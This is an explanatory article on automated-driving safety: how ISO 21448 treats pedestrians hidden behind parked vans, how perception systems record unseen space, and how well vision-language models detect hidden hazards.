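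In their analysis, the hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to slow in time, and the hazardous event is the collision. The car drives this way because it cannot correctly predict the behaviour of occluded pedestrians. They trace this to a specification insufficiency, since nobody specified that occluded areas may contain pedestrians. The weakness would be the same whether programmers wrote the planner by hand or trained a neural network, because both would rely on the same incomplete description of the environment.

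In their case study, Nolte and colleagues define the hazard as the potential injury of vulnerable road users, which is closer to what ISO calls harm. They also name a pedestrian in an occluded area as the triggering condition. The van that hides a possible pedestrian seems a better choice, because a triggering condition has to set off a reaction in the system, and a fully hidden pedestrian changes nothing in the sensor data. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a refinement of ISO's model, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) state the general rule that every triggering condition affects the system's input. Under their scheme, the hidden pedestrian would belong in the same category as road friction, which a camera does not register but which affects whether the car's behaviour ends in a crash.

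The choice of triggering condition affects how many hazardous cases are counted. Suppose a test car passes a thousand parked vans at 50 km/h and nobody is behind any of them. The log contains no hazardous behaviour if the triggering condition is the pedestrian, but a thousand cases if it is the van. Treating the van as the triggering condition therefore lets engineers correct the speed before the car encounters a pedestrian.

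In estimating risk, ISO 21448 separates how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the car is in a scenario where the hazard can do harm. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains, the two are generally not independent, and engineers have to allow for that. For example, outside a school at home time there are more parked cars blocking the view and more children. Multiplying the average frequency of blocked views by the average frequency of children would therefore underestimate how often the two occur together.

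### The remedies and what they leave open

To address the missing specification, Nolte and colleagues recommend that engineers include occlusions in the car's world model, which is its internal representation of the surroundings. They also recommend extending a skill on an industry list, "Responding to vulnerable road users", to cover occluded ones, and turning it into testable safety requirements.

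If neural networks do the perceiving and deciding, the training data need to change as well. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles and has a long clause on datasets. Nolte and colleagues derive a requirement, worded in that document's terms, that the training dataset must contain labelled occluded areas.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so the requirement to label areas that could hide a road user has to come from an analysis of how the car should drive. People who label pedestrians and cars have no reason to mark the empty-looking strip in front of a van unless someone tells them it matters.

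Labels could teach a network to recognise areas it cannot see into, but developers would still have to decide how slowly the car should go there. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) points out that this requires them to assume a braking capability, a reaction time, and a speed and body size for the person who may step out. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians but does not describe it. A developer could therefore add occluded areas to the world model and label thousands of them, and the car could still pass the van at 50 km/h.

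The case study is hypothetical and omits the risk assessment. Its safety goal, to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, is too absolute to test a design against, because a child can always step out within a moving car's stopping distance.

### Better detection mends only one kind of failure

Failing to recognise a pedestrian in full view is usually a performance insufficiency, which better sensors, more training data or a better network can reduce. It can also come from the specification. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, engineers choose a detection range that is too short for the roads where the car will drive.

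Even a perfect detector cannot detect a child who is completely hidden behind a van. The planner lacks a rule for this situation, and more accurate detection cannot provide one.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a planner meant for German motorways without pedestrians. Under its initial specification, the planner receives "a complete list of dynamic objects" nearby every 50 milliseconds, with reliable predictions for the next six seconds. No perception system can provide a list that includes hidden vehicles. If "complete" means only the visible ones, the planner cannot tell an empty lane from one that a lorry hides.

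Adding sensors has the same limit. Werling and colleagues imagine a car with three different sensors that brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to react is about 1 in 91,000. A van that hides a child breaks that assumption, because it blocks the camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

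Once a pedestrian has stepped out from behind a parked van, better detection lets the car brake sooner, but at 50 km/h it still cannot stop within 10 m. Slowing beside parked vans does not help a pedestrian on an open crossing whom the detector fails to recognise.

Werling and colleagues dislike using one label for both problems. They avoid the term "safety of the intended functionality" because missing a pedestrian is certainly not the system's intended behaviour. ISO's distinction between specification and performance removes much of the confusion, provided that engineers say which of the two they mean.

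### A half-hidden pedestrian and one lost in glare

Suppose the child stands behind a low parked car, and only her head and shoulders show above the bonnet. The sensors record part of her, so if the detector misses her, better detection could fix the failure. Engineers can also measure how well the detector performs. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, proposes testing pedestrian detectors separately on difficult subsets of images, including night scenes, glare, and people close to or overlapping with vehicles. The overlap test needs an outline of a person, so it can include this child only if she is partly visible.

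Detecting a partly hidden child still involves specification, because someone has to decide how much of a person must be visible before the detector is required to find her. If the requirement covers only people who are at least half visible, a detector that ignores a child who is one-third visible meets it, so the inadequacy is in the requirement. A better detector can find people who are less visible, but it still has a limit. If the child crouches until no part of her is visible, only a rule for how the car treats space it cannot see can protect her.

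A detector's good score on partly hidden people does not make the car safe around them, because other software lies between the detector and the car's movement. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which evaluates a lidar detector separately for each triggering condition, makes this point. It also explains that lowering the confidence threshold for accepting a detection reduces missed objects but lets in more false ones. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each condition only if the car can tell, while driving, which condition it is in.

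A pedestrian is crossing an open road with a low sun behind her. Nothing stands between her and the car, but the glare blinds the camera. A lidar might still detect her. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues list the low sun as a triggering condition and connect it to a performance insufficiency, namely perception that does not cope well enough with glare.

If no other sensor covers that part of the road, the car has no usable data on a place where someone may be, much as when it is beside the van. It would slow down only if its planner had a rule for unseen regions. Without that rule, a crash would result from the combination of the camera's sensitivity to glare and the planner's missing rule. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, and fixing either weakness would prevent the crash. In the van case, only the missing rule can be fixed.

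### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises the aim as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers change the design to deal with the known hazardous scenarios, test to find others, and keep watching after the car goes on sale. They also have to set a criterion for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

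A scenario is "unknown" when the developers are unaware of it. The car cannot detect whether a child is standing in front of a parked van, but engineers have known for years that one might be, and crash-test programmes stage this scene with a child dummy. Passing an ordinary parked van too fast is therefore a known hazardous scenario, and a developer who leaves it out of the specification cannot blame the unpredictability of traffic. If the car slows down enough, the scenario is still known but no longer hazardous.

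Unusual occlusions are more likely to be unknown. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, notes that nobody can specify all the combinations that pedestrians produce. A heap of snow left by a plough, a market stall or the raised tail-lift of a removal lorry may hide a child as effectively as a van does.

How many scenarios with hidden road users remain a problem depends on how engineers write the rule. A rule to slow down beside parked vehicles doesn't cover people hidden by snow or a stall. A rule to slow down beside any unseen region that could contain a person covers these cases, even if no engineer thought of them. This broader rule depends on the car correctly identifying which regions it cannot see, which could be difficult with something like a thin hedge that blocks some laser beams and lets others through.

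### How engineers look for triggering conditions

Engineers can look for triggering conditions by starting from a known weakness and asking which scenarios would expose it, or by going through the car's operating conditions and asking what each might do to the system. ISO 21448 lists many methods, including STPA. The STPA handbook divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of controllers and feedback loops, look for unsafe commands, and describe how each could come about.

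Graubohm, Loba and colleagues applied STPA to a Level 4 car and added a step for naming triggering conditions. They started from one hazard, coming closer to a pedestrian than is appropriate, and two behaviours that could cause it. The car might fail to stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or it might leave its lane towards one nearby. For each command in the system, they asked what would happen if a controller did not give it, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, or kept giving it for too long or too short a time. They found 14 unsafe commands, set aside two that involved a human remote operator, and derived 103 scenarios from the other 12.

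Only 55 of the 103 scenarios were relevant to SOTIF, since the rest involved causes such as failed control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. The researchers connected the 55 to 18 triggering conditions, including rain, dirt on the car and low sun. Some conditions could explain more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions.

STPA finds causes for hazards that someone has already written down, so it cannot show that the list of hazards is complete. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues warn that if analysts forget a hazardous behaviour, they will also miss the unsafe commands that lead to it. This could happen with hidden road users, because the two behaviours they list both concern a pedestrian who is already in or near the lane. Their analysis distinguishes a person who has been in the lane for some time from one who enters it suddenly, but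 it does not list driving too fast past a place where nobody is visible. An analyst could therefore trace a crash with a hidden pedestrian to late detection and recommend a faster detector.

Even a scenario named for a hidden road user can cover only what happens once that person is visible. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) uses a reference scenario called "Occluded Pedestrian". A pedestrian comes out from an occlusion into the neighbouring lane and stops at the centre line, and the car slows down and passes with as much room as its lane allows. The car responds well to the pedestrian once it can see her, but the scenario doesn't specify how fast it should have been going before she appeared.

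ISO 21448 also describes a search in the opposite direction, from known causes to the behaviour they produce. This avoids the problem of forgotten behaviours, but Graubohm, Loba and colleagues observe that it hardly helps to find new triggering conditions. They also leave open how to check that an STPA was thorough and how to carry one out for a whole vehicle. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), earlier analyses concentrated on the separate modules of conventional systems, but a car that runs on a single neural network may have no list of objects to inspect, and so no obvious place to notice that unseen regions have been left out.

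Software can also generate scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to write scene layouts, with features such as occlusion or a narrow passage, and runs them in a simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the simulated system violates a safety constraint at any time during the run. If the constraints only forbid collisions, a car that speeds past a van with nobody behind it passes. A constraint on speed near unseen regions would detect this behavior, but someone has to think of including it.

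Recordings of real traffic can reveal cases that nobody imagined, but a car's own recordings do not contain the people it never saw. *SinD 2.0* (2026) avoids this problem by filming signal-controlled junctions from drones. Its software estimates what each driver could see, identifies road users hidden from that driver's vehicle, and checks whether the two are converging. This finds people who were hidden and then came into conflict with a vehicle. It does not cover side streets away from the junctions, or hidden people who never came into conflict with a vehicle, such as a child who waits in front of a van until the car has gone.

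## How a perception system should record what it has not seen

A rule to slow down beside unseen regions works only if the planner receives a record of where those regions are. The record has to distinguish occupied space, space the sensors covered and found empty, and space they did not cover. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) defines hidden space as the area around the car minus the parts it has seen to be free and the parts that visible road users fill, and treats this remainder as unresolved.

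A perception system should record space it has not seen as unknown, because the right speed depends on how likely it is that someone is there and how badly a collision would injure them. If the system assumed the space was empty, it would be right at most parked vans, but the planner would have no reason to slow down for the vans that do hide someone. Marking all such space as occupied would stop the car at every van.

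### What a list of objects leaves out

A detector usually outputs a list of road users, each with a type, position, size and confidence score. The list is the same whether a stretch of pavement is visibly empty or hidden behind a hedge. The confidence scores don't distinguish the two cases, because they cover only what the detector has found.

The planner can sometimes recover part of the missing information. If a parked van is on the list, the planner can use simple geometry to calculate the area hidden behind it. Tan and colleagues do this with recordings from the American driverless-car company Waymo, drawing lines of sight from the car that stop at the outline of any recorded road user. Hedges, buildings and heaps of snow are not road users, so this method treats the space behind them as seen.

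A list of road users also doesn't record when mud is covering a lens. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) says that Apple's 2023 report to California's motor vehicle department described 11 occasions when something obstructed the sensors' view and the safety driver had to take over.

Common accuracy measures give developers little reason to fix this. Recall is the share of labelled road users that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that match a label. The scoring software for nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, deletes every labelled road user that has no lidar or radar points on it. Missing a fully hidden child therefore cannot lower a detector's score. If the detector did report a possible child in front of the van, the software would count a false alarm even if she were there.

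This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a detector can get a perfect score without recording any of a street's blind spots. To test how well a system records unseen space, developers would have to check separately how much of the space it marked free was really in view. Marking hidden space as free is the more serious error because it removes the car's reason to slow down, whereas marking visible space as unknown slows the car unnecessarily.

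### Drawing the unseen region

A common method divides the street into a grid of small cells, perhaps 20 cm across, and starts with all of them marked unknown. The software follows each laser beam outwards from the sensor. Cells the beam crosses become free, the cell where it reflects becomes occupied, and the cells beyond stay unknown. The space behind a snow heap, past the sensor's range or in front of a muddy lens stays unknown because no beam has cleared it, so engineers do not need to list everything that might block the view.

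Suppose the car's sensor is 15 m short of the parked van's front corner and will pass 1.5 m clear of the van's side. Beyond the corner, the line of sight that just clears it moves 10 cm towards the kerb with every metre. One metre past the van, the sensor can therefore see only the 10 cm of the strip in front of the van that lies farthest from the kerb. When the sensor is 3 m short of the corner, it can see 50 cm of the strip at the same point.

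A flat grid can also mark a cell free when a beam only passed over it. A beam that leaves a roof sensor 2 m above the road and reaches the ground 20 m away is still 1.5 m high at 5 m, where it would pass over a small child. The software therefore has to record how high above the road each beam passed. Beams that return no reflection also need care, because they may have hit a dark surface rather than passed through open space.

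Measurement errors make the edges of the region uncertain. In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024) deliberately underestimate what the car has seen, counting a point as free only when enough measurements support it. They also suggest a safety margin on measured distances. Theunisse (2024) measured such errors on a small wheeled robot in a Delft master's thesis, *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*. The lidar distances became much less accurate when a beam struck a surface at a shallow angle, and the robot's movement during a scan distorted the measurements further.

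Much of the unknown area doesn't matter, because it lies inside buildings or in gaps too small for a vehicle. In *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation*, Trentin, Medina-Lee and colleagues (2024) take the lanes from a digital map and keep only the hidden stretches above a minimum size. Tan and colleagues place possible vehicles in lanes and possible pedestrians on crossings, walkable areas and road edges. They keep a candidate only if its whole body would be out of sight.

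This trimming can remove the child in front of the van. The model that Nyberg and colleagues use confines pedestrians to walkable areas such as pavements and crossings, so it leaves out a child standing on the carriageway away from a crossing. Trentin and colleagues consider only vehicles. A map for town driving should therefore allow for pedestrians on the carriageway wherever parked vehicles line it.

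### Remembering what was empty a moment ago

The simplest systems work out the unseen region afresh at every moment. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, assume that a vehicle could be hidden at each critical edge of the car's view, and allow for every speed it might have. This is cautious, but it ignores what the car saw a second ago. If a stretch of road was empty then, it can hold a car now only if one has had time to drive in. Systems with a memory use a simple rule:

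possible hidden positions now = positions that hidden road users could have reached since the last look − positions in view now

Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn across an oncoming lane. It sees that the first 70 m of that lane are empty. Immediately afterwards, a lorry hides everything beyond 20 m. Assume that nobody drives backwards or faster than 14 m/s (50 km/h), and ignore the length of vehicles. A car that had been just out of view at 70 m could be no nearer than 56 m after one second and 42 m after two. By then the lorry has moved and hides only the stretch from 30 to 50 m, and the rest of the first 70 m is in view and empty.

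| Time | Hidden from view | Could hold a car, given what was seen before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Beyond 70 m | Beyond 70 m |
| 1 s | Beyond 20 m | Beyond 56 m |
| 2 s | 30–50 m and beyond 70 m | 42–50 m and beyond 70 m |
| 3 s | 30–50 m and beyond 70 m | 30–50 m and beyond 70 m |

Without a memory, the planner would have to allow for a car anywhere in the area given in the middle column. With a memory, the area behind the lorry where a car could be is only 8 m long at two seconds, but it fills the whole 20 m again by three seconds, because a car at 42 m could have driven on. If the waiting car had watched both ends of that stretch throughout and seen nothing enter, it could have kept the stretch marked as empty for as long as the lorry hid it.

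The result depends on the assumed top speed. A driver doing 72 km/h could reach 30 m within two seconds, a position the table rules out. Nyberg and colleagues allow for 120% of the speed limit in their simulations. The same allowance here would move the nearest possible position at two seconds from 42 m to about 37 m.

Wang, Burger and Stiller (2021), in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, keep track of possible speeds as well. If a 20 m stretch has been hidden for four seconds and the car has watched both ends, any vehicle still inside has averaged less than 5 m/s. Their software divides the hidden lane into boxes, each covering 0.2 m of positions and 1 m/s of speeds. At every step it enlarges each box to include everything a vehicle could do by accelerating at up to 3 m/s² or braking at up to 4 m/s². The furthest position in a box, s, becomes

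s + v·t + ½·a·t²

where v is the highest speed in the box, a is the maximum acceleration and t is the time since the last step (with a cap at the speed limit). The software then deletes any box that has come into view.

Wang and colleagues compared this with the method of Orzechowski and colleagues in two simulated scenes. When the car joined a main street past a fixed obstacle, it had ruled out almost every hidden vehicle after about 3.5 seconds. When it crossed a junction where a slow vehicle blocked the view, this took about 2.5 seconds. In both scenes the car braked less and drove faster than it did without a memory. The researchers also simulated 1,000 vehicles moving randomly in hidden areas, and the remaining boxes covered every vehicle still out of sight. This was a mild test, because random movements are seldom extreme.

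The advantage disappears when the car can watch only one end of a hidden stretch, as at the corner of a building, because vehicles can enter from the far end at any speed. Wang and colleagues also assume that vehicles follow the centre of the lane. Theunisse objects that this assumption undermines the safety guarantee, because a motorcycle may ride to one side, where it could stay hidden while the centre line is in view.

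Nyberg and colleagues track possible positions across the whole width of the lane, but not speeds. They simulated a left turn where a building and a passing vehicle blocked the view, and also tested a roadside sensor that sent the car a map of the space it detected as free.

| Version | What the car did |
|---|---|
| No memory | Stopped completely |
| Roadside sensor, no memory | Stopped completely |
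| Memory | Slowed down |
| Memory and roadside sensor | Kept its target speed |

The roadside sensor did not help on its own because the passing vehicle hid the same piece of road from both sensors. With a memory, the car could rule out a hidden vehicle there, since that vehicle would have had to reverse into the space.

The researchers then staged a similar scene with three trucks on truck maker Scania's test track. Software on the turning truck marked the lane behind a construction truck as free, although neither the turning truck nor the one acting as a roadside sensor could see there at that moment. The method kept working when some radio messages were lost. The test shows that the method can run on real hardware, but one staged scene is not enough to measure how often it would wrongly mark a lane as free.

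Theunisse's robot crossed a small test junction 2.2 seconds faster with memory than without. Errors in working out what the robot could see limited this gain more than any other kind of error.

The benefit of checking earlier frames varied more in recorded traffic. Tan and colleagues generated possible hidden road users in eight Waymo scenes and removed those whose past movements would have brought them into view. Checking against 20 earlier frames instead of one removed 18% of the candidates on average, ranging from 5% to 35% between scenes. The figure was higher for pedestrians (22%) than for vehicles (18%), probably because pedestrians move too slowly to have come from far away.

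Memory helps very little with the child in front of the van, because the car has usually never seen that spot. Even if it had just seen the spot empty, a child one metre away on the pavement could get there in half a second at 2 m/s.

### Passing the record to the planner

The planner can receive unseen space as a marked region, as phantom road users or as a probability map.

Marking a region as possibly occupied stays closest to what the sensors recorded. In the Scania test, the software labelled each piece of lane as seen to be free, possibly occupied, or hidden but inferred to be free. Nyberg and colleagues treat a possibly occupied region as a mass of points, so they don't have to guess the shape of a hidden road user. The drawback is that the planner also allows for obstacles smaller than any real one, in slivers of space where no vehicle would fit. The planner needs a rule for how to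 behave near a marked region.

A phantom road user is a hypothetical pedestrian or vehicle, usually placed at the edge of the unseen region, where a real one would emerge soonest. Software written for visible road users can often handle it with few changes. But one phantom has to stand for many possibilities, and a child standing still at the van's corner calls for a different response from one running out. The phantom may also persist after the car has seen enough to rule it out, unless the software updates it. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) therefore combines phantoms with tracking of the hidden area over time.

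A probability map gives each cell a number, so the planner can treat a school gate differently from a blank wall. But grid software often gives a cell it has never observed a value of 0.5, the same value as a cell with contradictory measurements. That value is a default and doesn't estimate how likely the cell is to contain a hidden road user. Realistic values require evidence about where different road users tend to be.

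Some maps that look similar do not contain probabilities. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues, 2023) turns possible hidden positions into a smooth "risk field", which rates how undesirable it is for the car to be in each place. The field can give pedestrians and vehicles different weights, but these reflect the designers' priorities, not how often people are there.

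It makes sense to store the region marked as unseen and how it has changed, and to derive phantom road users or occupancy probabilities from it when the planner needs them. This is because the software cannot work out what the sensors covered from a single phantom or an occupancy probability of 0.5.

### When phantom vehicles count as real

Trentin and colleagues tested a planner that does not distinguish phantom vehicles from visible ones. Their software places a phantom where a hidden stretch of lane meets the car's field of view and predicts the phantom's movements over the next few seconds. The planner receives these predictions on the same grid as those for visible vehicles. The researchers ran each of two simulated scenes three times, once with the phantoms, once without them, and once with a car that could see everything.

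In one scene, a stationary vehicle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road, so the car has to use the oncoming lane to overtake. The car without phantoms pulled out, saw an oncoming vehicle too late, stopped in the middle of the lane and was in a collision. The car with phantoms almost stopped behind the stationary vehicle and continued when that vehicle moved off, much as the all-seeing car did. Later in the run it drove more slowly than the all-seeing car, because the software had placed a phantom in its own lane at the limit of its view.

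In the other scene, the car turns left across two lanes while a waiting vehicle blocks its view. Without phantoms, it had to brake hard and stopped 6.4 m further forward than in the other two runs, but avoided a collision. With phantoms, it waited for the view to clear and reached its destination 3.8 seconds later than the all-seeing car, which could detect from the start that it was safe to go.

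| Scene | Without phantoms | With phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collision | No collision, progress close to that of the all-seeing car |
| Left turn | Hard braking, no collision | No hard braking, arrived 3.8 s after the all-seeing car |

The study tested only two scenes, so it cannot show how often phantoms prevent crashes or how much time they add to an ordinary journey. The other vehicles also kept a constant speed, whereas a real oncoming driver might have braked. To predict each phantom's movement, the software averaged three starting speeds using weights that the researchers had set by experiment, so the prediction may understate the danger from an unusually fast vehicle.

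The 3.8-second delay comes mainly from the missing view, since any car that waits for a clear view will lose time compared with one that can see through vehicles. The slower driving behind a phantom vehicle on an open road is a stronger argument than the delay against treating phantom and visible vehicles alike. A planner can discount phantoms that pose little threat, or move the car to where it can check whether they exist, if its input marks which vehicles are phantoms. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova make this possible by keeping visible and possible hidden road users separate in the planner's input.

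### What end-to-end models keep

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. In between, it computes large arrays of numbers, which many models combine with arrays from earlier moments. These arrays could therefore encode that a child walked behind a van two seconds ago, or that the van blocks the view. But unless developers add an explicit output for unseen space, nobody can read directly from the arrays whether they contain this information.

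Training may not encourage the model to keep information about hidden space. Many models learn by imitating recorded human driving, and in the SWOV simulator, drivers who had learned to look towards hidden places did not reliably slow down for them. In most recordings nobody emerges, so a model that ignores hidden space will seldom make a visible mistake. According to Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, many learned prediction models produce only the single most likely forecast, and such models often fail to account for road users emerging from hidden places.

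Some end-to-end models also output detected objects or a map of occupied space, which engineers can inspect. Developers could add an output for unseen space and train it on labels that software computes by tracing the beams in lidar recordings, which would take much less work than marking the hidden areas by hand. Accurate output would show that the network can identify unseen regions, but the planned path might still not depend on them.

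A more direct check is to edit a recorded scene and see whether the planned speed changes. The edit should replace the van with a trailer of the same width that is too low to hide a child. If the model plans the same speed past the trailer as past the van, it is probably not allowing for anyone hidden behind the van. Replacing the van with an empty kerb would not be enough, because the car might have slowed only for the narrower road.

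## Judging from context whether someone may be hidden

A car that has recorded which regions it cannot see still has to judge which of them are likely to hide someone. It can use the type of place, the time of day, the behaviour of the road users it can see, and indirect signs of a hidden person, such as a radar echo or a message from another car.

### The type of place and the time of day

The simplest evidence is how often people appear in places of a given type. Suppose a fleet of cars has passed 100,000 parked vans on ordinary streets, and someone stepped out from behind 10 of them. It has also passed 2,000 parked vans outside schools between 8 and 9 in the morning, and someone stepped out from behind 6. The rate is 1 in 10,000 on ordinary streets and 1 in 333 outside schools, about thirty times higher. These figures are invented, but a company could count real ones, because its cars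 record the people who step out.

Counting works for common situations, such as a bus at a stop or a van near a crossing, but less well as the categories get narrower. Six cases outside schools could easily have been three or ten by chance, and a market stall beside a playground may not occur in the recordings at all.

In their classification of hazards, Yan and colleagues rate the link between a cue and a hidden hazard as weak in every case. Drivers sometimes have to combine cues. A bush beside the road means little by itself, but if a sign also announces a ramp ahead, a vehicle may be about to emerge from behind the bush. The absence of something can also be a cue, as when a junction has no traffic lights and a hidden vehicle may drive straight in. Yan and colleagues consider absences the hardest cues for people to notice.

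For these reasons, researchers have turned to vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. Their training on huge collections of images and text has taught them what schools and building sites look like and what tends to happen there. They might therefore recognise a risky place without anyone having written a rule for it.

### Finding the hidden road user who matters

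Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, tested whether vision-language models can pick out the hidden road users that should change a car's plan. They used the nuScenes driving recordings and counted a road user as hidden if less than 40% of it was visible. To find the ones that mattered, they ran a planner with and without knowledge of the hidden road users and measured how far its plan changed:

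D = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability the planner assigns to each possible movement of the car when it has data on all road users, and q is the probability when it has data only on visible ones. Suppose q is 90% for keeping speed and 10% for slowing down. When data on a cyclist behind a lorry is added, p is 20% for keeping speed and 80% for slowing down. D is then 0.2·ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. If adding a pedestrian behind a house doesn't change the probabilities, D is 0.

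The researchers kept the two-second windows with the highest values, 1,000 for training and 250 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote the reference answers, which cover the type of road user, what blocks the view, where the road user is and how urgent the danger is. The answers also name the clue, which may be a visible part of the road user, other people's reactions, a trace from a moment earlier, or light such as a headlamp beam.

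The table shows the average share of correct answers over seven multiple-choice questions, before and after training on the new examples. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 1 | 9% | 55% |
| InternVL3.5, 14 | 37% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 | 30% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 | 44% | not trained |
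| Gemma 3, 12 | 27% | 59% |

A trained model with 3 billion parameters did better than an untrained one with 72 billion. The choice of training examples also mattered. When Chahe and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on randomly chosen hidden road users instead, it scored 41%. Training barely worsened the models' answers about visible traffic.

The models learned something about clues but very little about urgency, which matters most to a planner. On urgency, several models scored exactly 54.8%, and their other statistics match those of a model that always gives the most common answer. The best trained model reached only 57.6%. By the same calculation, always naming the most common type of clue would apparently score 71%, while the best trained model scored 81%.

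GPT-5 was given the type and position of each hidden road user before it described the clues for the reference answers, so it may have found clues that nobody would notice without knowing the answer. Many of the road users were partly visible, and a better detector might have found those. Every test scene contained a hidden road user, so the study cannot show how often a model would report one on an empty street.

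### Datasets of possible hazards

Other datasets test whether models can predict what might go wrong in a scene. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-Modal AI for Driving Hazard Prediction* (Charoenpitaks, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DHPR, a dataset built from 14,975 dashcam images. Online workers imagined the car travelling at 1.5 times the speed they thought likely, then described an accident that could follow within seconds. In one image, a pedestrian raises a hand towards a taxi, which may stop abruptly.

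DHPR mostly covers overt hazards, because the workers had to draw boxes around one to three visible objects and base the accident on them. Of the 1,000 test hazards, 413 involve speeding or braking, 305 involve merging traffic and only 84 are classed as pedestrian hazards. A later dataset, in *INSIGHT* (2025), is simpler, with one annotator marking a single area to watch in each of 1,000 images.

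*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying covert hazards. Its dataset, PotentialRiskQA, has 523 clips filmed from cars, 245 of which involve a blind zone. Experts marked when the first clue appeared, when the hazard came into view, and when the crash or near-crash happened. The median time from the first clue to the visible hazard was 1.63 seconds.

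The researchers trained seven small models on these clips, and a larger model scored their answers from 0 to 1 against the experts' notes. Training improved the models' driving advice much more than their ability to name the hidden danger. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the score for advice rose from 0.60 to 0.81, and the score for naming the danger rose from 0.36 to 0.39. Since every clip leads to a crash or near-crash, "slow down" is nearly always good advice, and a model can learn to give it without identifying the danger.

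The most common error in the poor answers that Liu and colleagues inspected was giving a road user the wrong position or action, which happened in 81% of them. The 8-billion-parameter model was also slow, taking 2.35 seconds to produce a full answer on a data-centre chip. In more than half of the clips, the hazard would have come into view before the answer was complete.

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh, where buses and trucks often block the view and people cross informally. All three were about 89% accurate at judging whether a major hazard was present, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 89.0%. They did far worse at judging whether a danger was immediate or latent. MiniCPM-V-4.6 never output "latent", although 404 of the images had that label. InternVL3-8B identified none of the 58 high-severity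 cases.

These were small open models, and Al Maruf and colleagues caution against assuming that larger or proprietary ones fail as often. The labels are also open to dispute, since four undergraduates wrote them and each image had only one initial annotator. But the benchmark includes 55 scenes without a major hazard, while the other datasets have almost none because their makers chose scenes that contained hazards.

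### Dark and blurred images

A model that judges a place by its appearance also depends on a clear image. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) darkened and blurred pictures of city streets, or covered part of them with a black rectangle. They then tested three models on what was in the scene and whether it was safe to go forward. They conclude that moderate damage to the image causes severe failures.

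Their figures support a different worry, that the models were already failing on clean images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, missed at least one safety-critical object in 94% of both the clean images and the darkest ones. Its rate of wrong safety judgements rose from 58% to 78% in the dark but fell to 24% with moderate blur, so it followed no clear pattern. Qwen2-VL was wrong about safety in every clean image, mainly because only 4% of its replies contained a usable yes or no.

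Cheng and Li count a non-committal reply as a failure. In one of their examples, a GPT-family model answers "uncertain" because a black rectangle in the centre of the picture blocks much of the scene. For a car approaching a blind spot, that is the right answer and a good reason to slow down. Software that uses these models should therefore accept "uncertain" as a valid reply.

### What another driver's braking reveals

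Another driver may have a view of the place that the automated car cannot see. Suppose that a car in the next lane stops just before a pedestrian crossing and hides part of it. The driver may have stopped for someone who is crossing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person is there, given that the car stopped:

P(person | stopped) = P(stopped | person) · P(person) / P(stopped)

Suppose someone is on the hidden part of the crossing 2% of the time. Drivers stop 90% of the time when someone is there and 5% of the time when nobody is, perhaps to drop off a passenger. The probability of a stop is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067. If a driver stops, the probability that someone is there rises from 2% to 0.018/0.067, or about 27%.

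The result depends heavily on how often drivers stop for other reasons. If there is a queue ahead and 60% of drivers would stop anyway, the probability rises only from 2% to 3%. If the car does not stop, the probability falls to about 0.2%. The 0.2% figure holds only if the other driver is paying attention, since a distracted driver could go straight over an occupied crossing and make it look empty.

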